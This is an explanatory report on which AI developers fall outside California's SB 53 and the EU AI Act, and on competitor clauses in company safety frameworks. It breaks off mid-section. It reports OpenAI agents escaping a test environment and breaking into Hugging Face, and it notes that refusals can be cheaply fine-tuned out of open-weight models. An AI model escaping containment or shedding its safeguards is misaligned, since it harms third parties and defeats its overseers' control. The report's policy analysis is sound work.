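# How AI developers outside California and EU frontier law affect the safeguards of those inside it

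## Which AI developers do the California and EU laws leave out?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. The European Union's AI Act is much broader, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce its chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Which developers each law covers depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs.

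A covered developer has frontier-model safety duties under California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act or both. An outside developer is one that those duties do not reach in practice, because it trains with too little compute, earns too little revenue, or is based where enforcement is difficult. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that detect misuse, restricting who gets access, or protecting the model's weights from theft. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

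### California's two tiers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

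Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, with the release date, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

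Developers in the upper tier, called large frontier developers, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies and how it secures unreleased weights. In its transparency reports, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. SB 53 does not require any particular safeguard, so developers have considerable freedom over what they commit to in their frameworks.

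California's Attorney General can sue only large frontier developers, for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

The legislature also defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. Information from a model does not count if people can get it in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook as such a source,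 but not to a competitor's chatbot.

The legislature deliberately left out smaller developers, citing in the act's findings the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

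New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in 2026 and now uses the same two thresholds as California's law. Illinois' SB 315 also targets the most powerful models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

SB 53's reach could still change, because the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute did so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws had come through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing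 and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that Newsom published recommendations on 18 November under which California would set baseline standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. If "all" is meant literally, the standards would remove much of the current exemption for smaller developers. These are only proposals, and the 10^26 threshold stands until the legislature changes it.

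### The EU's lower line and longer reach

The AI Act imposes safety duties comparable to California's only for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test.

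The Commission can depart from the 10^25 presumption in either direction. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and it can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in an annex reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. California's regulators have no equivalent power, so SB 53 does not cover a developer under 10^26, however capable its model is.

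The Act calls whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name the "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once a model is classified, its provider must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

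A provider whose model falls below the EU's systemic-risk class is exempt from the frontier safety obligations but still has others. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

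On paper, the Act applies to companies established anywhere if they place a model on the EU market. The Commission says this includes making it available through an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), a download, a cloud service or an app. Article 54, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a non-EU provider to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the documentation and answers to the Commission's AI Office, and must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

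The Act exempts open-source developers from only some of its duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* lifts the two documentation duties, and Article 54 lifts the duty to appoint a representative. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution, so an open-weight model with a restrictive licence may not qualify. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether the weights are open or closed.

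The EU law still covers developers that decline to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply. They have to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

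### Working out where a model falls

Few developers publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it from two numbers that some of them do publish:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. "Active" matters because many recent models contain a large number of specialised sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

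6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the EU line and a thirtieth of California's. The table repeats the sum for three other Chinese open-weight models, using the figures their developers published.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of EU line | Share of California line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
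| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% | 4.8% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3.0% |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% | 2.4% |

All four companies have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate their current training compute. A successor to DeepSeek-V3 with twice the active parameters and twice the training tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU threshold but only 13% of California's.

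The formula also leaves out some compute that SB 53 counts. Its token counts cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that developers use afterwards to improve reasoning and agentic work. The omission hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, because the stages after pre-training would have to use twice as much compute as pre-training to reach the EU threshold and about 29 times as much to reach California's. It matters more for newer models, because developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

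Developers sometimes leave out one of the two inputs, active parameters or training tokens. The French company Mistral AI gave 41 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, but no token count. The model would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations at about 41 trillion tokens. Alibaba gave 36 trillion tokens and a total of over a trillion parameters for Qwen3-Max, but no active count. That model would pass the threshold at about 46 billion active parameters. Either model could plausibly be above or below the threshold. Regulators can demand the actual figure from a developer that cooperates, but everyone else has to guess. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, since it told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

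### Four ways of being outside

The most common reason the laws leave out a developer is that its models were trained with too little compute, and this is the only reason that depends purely on the model. It keeps every model in the table out of SB 53 and, unless the Commission designates them, out of the EU's systemic-risk class. Training compute doesn't measure the company's size, and it measures what the model can do only indirectly. A developer can get more capability from the same compute with better algorithms or through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers also lose this exemption as their training runs grow, unless they deliberately stay under a threshold.

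Low revenue matters much less. Only California has a revenue test, and falling below the threshold only moves a developer from the upper tier to the lower. A start-up that raised a few billion dollars from investors, spent much of it on a 10^26 training run and had almost no sales would still owe a transparency report and incident reports. But it would not have to publish a safety framework, and it would face no civil penalty for ignoring its other duties. There can't be many such companies, because a run of that size is very expensive and the affiliate rule counts a parent company's income. The revenue test doesn't exempt Alibaba from anything, since it takes in more than $100 billion a year. On the published figures, only compute keeps Alibaba out of SB 53. If it trains a model past 10^26, it will enter the upper tier, at least formally.

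SB 53 may cover developers outside California on paper, but the state would probably struggle to enforce it against one with no presence there. The law has no clause on territorial reach, and it defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model without saying where that person must be. The only route to a penalty is a civil action by the Attorney General. A California court would need jurisdiction over the company, and the state would then need something to collect from, such as the assets of a developer with offices and customers in San Francisco. A developer in Hangzhou that has neither, and that follows only Chinese rules, could probably disregard a $1 million judgment.

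The EU is better placed than California to regulate foreign providers, because the AI Act covers them explicitly and carries larger penalties. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The same maximum applies to providers of general-purpose models. The EU can also cut a company off from its market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), which named DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office would monitor.

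So far the Commission has mostly asked providers for information, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he represents model providers before the AI Office. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said the safety requests went to about ten firms with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that Chinese companies had also received questions, but TVN24 doesn't make clear whether those concerned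 safety or only copyright. If a provider's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

Some evidence suggests that a Chinese developer will respond to a European regulator. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes how Italy's competition authority closed a case against DeepSeek in December 2025 after the company promised, among other things, to display a permanent warning in Italian that its answers may contain mistakes. This is weak evidence for harder cases. The main commitments were banners on a consumer website, which required little of DeepSeek, and nobody had to collect a fine. DeepSeek also presumably wanted to keep its Italian users. A foreign developer that only posts weights for download, with no European subsidiary or sales, is equally subject to the AI Act but has far less to lose if the Commission acts against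 it.

The laws may fully cover a developer without reaching the copies of model weights it has already released. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Training the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act gives Meta until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission can hold Meta to its duties and order corrective measures, but it cannot retrieve the weights from everyone who has them.

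The people who modify published model weights are mostly outside both laws too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. California's SB 53 has much the same effect, because whether someone is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power they have used. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights", but this requirement doesn't cover weights that are already public.

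## What do covered developers' own rules say about rivals with weaker safeguards?

SB 53 lets large frontier developers choose what their safety frameworks contain. Some developers' frameworks include a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safeguards, or its willingness to pause, depend on what other developers do, such as building an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI sets a required level of safeguards but may lower it because of a rival. Anthropic promises to hold back its most powerful models only when no close rival is careless.

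### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have such safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

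Section 4.3 contains the exception. It concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what the world already faces. The exception applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, but only under three conditions:

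- OpenAI must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

The adjustment applies only to the capability area in question, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker protection against bioweapons. OpenAI can also choose not to adjust anything.

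OpenAI doesn't explain what would count as rigorous confirmation. It would be hard to get for a closed model, because OpenAI can't see most of a competitor's monitoring or test the model with its refusals switched off. It would be much easier for an open-weight model, which OpenAI could download and test after removing its refusals. OpenAI is therefore most likely to get confirmation about developers who release open weights, many of whom are outside developers.

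OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than these same rivals barely limits what it can do. Once someone has removed the refusals from a downloaded model, no safeguards remain, so almost anything OpenAI does is more protective. The main remaining limit is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. Section 4.3 also has no rule for restoring OpenAI's safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

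Critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The obvious worry is a race to the bottom, with each developer justifying weaker safeguards by pointing to the last one that cut its own. OpenAI says in the clause that it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, also promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk.

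The answer is partly right. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI and a second company with the same clause are both at 8, and an outside developer releases a dangerous model at 2. Neither company can cite the other to drop below it, because each must stay more protective than any developer it cites. But both can cite the outside developer and drop to 3, provided they judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. The clauses therefore limit how far the two companies can lower their protection, but the limit depends on the least careful developer with a dangerous enough model.

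### Rivals as an input to every decision

OpenAI also considers other developers in its ordinary decisions, not only in the exceptional case covered by section 4.3. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a deployment are good enough. It considers the model's capabilities, the harms they could cause, the planned safeguards and the "baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

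None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies to this review, so OpenAI doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously, announce anything or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It could leave its required level of safeguards unchanged and still decide, partly because of a rival's release, that borderline safeguards meet it. It is hard to say how often this would change a decision, because OpenAI has published no rule for weighing the four factors. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarise or redact it.

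Rivals have less influence over whether OpenAI calls a model dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a competitor's chatbot released in 2026 doesn't change the comparison. The cybersecurity threshold has no baseline year. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI could argue that a rival's model had already removed them.

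The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's involvement. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, so the board is the only check outside the leadership's control when OpenAI uses section 4.3.

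### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI may soon replace these rules. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

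OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The company was still applying its Preparedness Framework and linked to its page on the April 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. The September post described stronger safeguards for Astra, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a revised framework before the announcement.

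Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced that the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of a training run. It isn't clear whether this is the same project as the rewrite. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, described safety cases as part of the company's process and said that its new requirements were slowing releases. Version 3 of the Preparedness Framework doesn't appear to have come out by late November 2026, so Section 4.3 still stands, but it isn't known whether the rewrite will keep it.

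### Anthropic's promises and when they lapse

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because it believes that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace of development.

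The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises to do itself is wider for more dangerous models. For a model that could help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations continuously. It promises to keep or improve its present protections regardless of what rivals do. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users and security for the model weights.

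Anthropic promises protections at least as strong, applied to more uses, for a model that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind. Its recommendation for the industry is considerably stricter. It says a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model wouldn't make even well-funded groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation.

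Anthropic makes further commitments in an appendix on competitors, which sets out three scenarios, but mostly for models it calls "highly capable". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The label also applies if AI progress is twice as fast as before, AI automation of research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely.

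**Anthropic is in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic will match or exceed its competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can tell what that is, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will delay its own work until it reaches that level.

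If another company introduces a measure that reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it for similar or less effort or cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match the result, but it won't necessarily delay anything. This promise isn't limited to highly capable models.

Anthropic's two promises to delay leave out the important case. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build a highly capable model, and one competitor can't show that its risks are contained. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful. A single careless competitor is enough to make the second condition fail, however good the other competitor's safeguards are. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this leaves the choice to Anthropic.

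The two companies' rules also differ on what happens when a company lacks information about its rivals. If OpenAI can't confirm what a rival has done, the exception in section 4.3 doesn't apply and the required safeguards stay in place. If Anthropic can't find out how close its competitors are or how well they protect their models, the conditions for its promises to delay may not be met, in which case those promises don't bind it. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgment.

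An outside developer affects Anthropic's promises to delay only if it has a highly capable model or will "soon" have one. Anthropic doesn't define "soon". A company that publishes strong open-weight models but is well behind the frontier wouldn't release Anthropic from either promise.

### Anthropic's rules on marginal risk

A rival that is further behind can still affect Anthropic's decisions through the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which explain the dangers of its models and why it thinks going ahead is justified. These reports may include a marginal risk analysis, which Anthropic defines as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" should rule out some arguments. Published weights usually pose an unavoidable risk, but it is not obvious that a model does if a rival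 is only planning it or could still withdraw it.

Anthropic accepts extra duties if it finds that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The report must then cover four matters:

- what Anthropic knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
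- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to alert the public to the risks and to encourage regulation.

Anthropic must also report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, so it cannot call a model low-risk merely because other models are equally risky.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must also explicitly approve the report. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI has, because OpenAI's board can reverse a decision but doesn't have to approve it. Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major, so the chief executive and the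 officer may be the ones who decide whether they need the extra approval.

The public may not see the whole comparison, because Anthropic can redact a report for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety. It must disclose that it has redacted the report, and at least 200 employees receive the full version. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for it.

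### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society much less if only one developer adopted them. It added that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It set no standard of proof and no minimum level of protection for a case where others did not.

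In defining a dangerous model, Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework counted a catastrophic outcome only if it was "net new", meaning that people could not already bring it about with existing tools and resources. OpenAI borrowed this test, acknowledging that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria, but excluded frontier AI from the existing tools and gave those available as of 2021 as an example. Without a cut-off like this, each capable open-weight model can become one of the existing tools, so the next model adds less that counts as new.

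xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It set a numerical target for refusals, under which its deployed systems should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. A fixed number doesn't move when a competitor releases something, though xAI can still rewrite it. All three companies may have changed their wording since 2025, as developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

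The table compares the clauses that set out a response to other developers.

| Provision | Trigger | Proof required | Floor | Publicity | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | More protective than the rival | Public acknowledgement, with information to support the claim | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse |
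| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Every deployment decision | Review of rivals' deployments and public evidence | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | General reasoning for major deployments | As above |
| Anthropic, in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Clear evidence | Strong argument that risk is contained | No specific announcement | Not specified; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |
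| Anthropic, competitors with strong safety | All close competitors can show that risk is contained | Strong evidence | At least the competitors' overall level | No specific announcement | As above |
| Anthropic, better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a significantly better measure at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Significant effort to match it | No specific announcement | As above |
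| Anthropic, marginal risk | Industry-wide risk is high and other models help justify going ahead | An account of what Anthropic knows about competitors | Planned protections that do not depend on rivals | Risk report, possibly redacted | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and trust if the role is major |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | None stated | None stated | None stated | Not stated in the clause |

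These clauses apply to both covered and outside rivals. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI model developer" and Anthropic to "competitors". A San Francisco company that ignored its duties under SB 53 could trigger section 4.3, and so could a Hangzhou company that never had such duties. OpenAI would find the San Francisco company's safeguards easier to check, because SB 53 would require that company to publish a framework and transparency reports.

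Anthropic distinguishes regulated from unregulated developers in its recommendations for protecting model weights. It would base the level of security on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers under such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats, but a capable developer outside one would be a reason for stronger safeguards because it might steal the weights. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, much as California's legislature did.

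### What the law adds

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's published framework enforceable. The developer must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

The act doesn't prohibit competitor clauses. Since it sets no minimum safeguards, a developer could include a competitor clause in its framework and comply with the law by following that framework. It probably wouldn't have to give the state a justification for using the clause, because it would be applying the framework, not changing it. The legal force of a competitor clause therefore depends largely on which document it appears in.

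OpenAI's competitor clause is in its Preparedness Framework, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

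Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, based on how likely and how large the harm would be, plus a safety margin. If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. It must also document why the risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. The framework doesn't list a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to accept more risk. So if OpenAI lowered its safeguards under section 4.3, any model the laws cover would still have to pass this separate test.

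The test is less strict than it sounds. OpenAI gives no number for acceptable risk and calls deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment". It lists market analyses among the sources for its risk assessments. Its lowest cybersecurity tier covers models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources", and an open-weight model that anyone can download might count as one. OpenAI also says the two documents overlap and together set out its practices, so it could argue that section 4.3 informs what is acceptable. A regulator could answer that OpenAI left the clause out of the document it must follow. The regulator's reading seems closer to the text, but no court appears to have considered the question.

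Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance documents. The policy's promises to delay and its requirement that the board and the trust approve some reports are therefore probably not enforceable under SB 53 unless the compliance documents repeat them.

The EU's code of practice, completed in July 2025, is more specific about accepting risk. Companies that sign its safety chapter define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and add a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. This test applies to the company's own model, with no stated allowance for what rivals have released.

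The code does mention other companies' models elsewhere. Signatories can study the capabilities of models on the market when they gather background information on a risk. They can also do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and OpenAI uses this rule in deciding when to update its reports to the AI Office. But the reference model must have acceptable risks, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison, so a rival's poorly protected model shouldn't qualify.

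Even a voluntary framework can have legal consequences if a company misrepresents what it does. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, including those made outside the official framework. California's consumer law may reach further. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

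Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes to its practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. These are allegations, and the case isn't about section 4.3. But if a court accepts that broken safety promises can be deceptive, OpenAI would take a legal risk by lowering its safeguards in response to a rival without making the public acknowledgement it has promised.

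## When does a rival's model justify weaker safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic give much the same reason for taking rivals into account: a safeguard does less good when people can get a similar model elsewhere without it. As Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The argument runs as follows:

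1. A rival offers a model with the same dangerous capability but weaker safeguards.
2. People whom the covered developer blocks can switch to the rival's model.
3. The covered developer's strict safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
4. Those safeguards still have costs. They refuse some legitimate requests, and they take time and money that the developer could spend on other work.

If all four steps are true, the covered developer seems to have a good reason to relax its safeguards. Most of the disagreement is about the second step and how much of the third follows from it.

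### The case for measuring marginal risk

The best academic support for this reasoning comes from research on open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should measure the marginal risk of such models compared with closed models and older technology. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can Wikipedia. Researchers may therefore decide that the model is a serious threat if they count every dangerous answer, but not if they count only what it adds to a web search.

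Kapoor and colleagues' method starts with a specific threat and the people who might carry it out. The analyst works out what risk and defences would exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add risk, and assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this method and found that six were incomplete.

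They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security holes automatically, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models were much easier for non-experts to use, and users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person.

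The cybersecurity result is from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. It is weak evidence about models like OpenAI's Astra, which has since crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking. The result on sexual images is more relevant to the argument about rivals. People who wanted to make these images already had an alternative, yet the new models still made the problem much worse, which suggests that not everyone was able or willing to use the alternative.

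The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight. Suppose an outside developer publishes a model that is as good at hacking as a covered developer's, and someone posts a copy with the refusals removed. Nobody can recall either version. Serious attackers download the copy, so the covered developer's refusals mostly affect people with good reasons to ask, such as security staff testing their own company's network. Strict refusals could even push attackers from a service that can monitor them and close their accounts to a model running unobserved on their own computers.

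That last point depends on the covered developer noticing the attackers. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it reliably would, because people often look for security holes for legitimate reasons, and their use looks like an attacker's. They also don't claim that their method can settle whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and misses dangers nobody has thought of yet. They asked whether publishing weights adds risk, whereas a closed developer that wants to relax its safeguards has to show that the people it stops blocking would have done about as much harm anyway.

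### A simple model of switching

A simplified formula shows what that would take. It is an illustration, not an estimate of real misuse:

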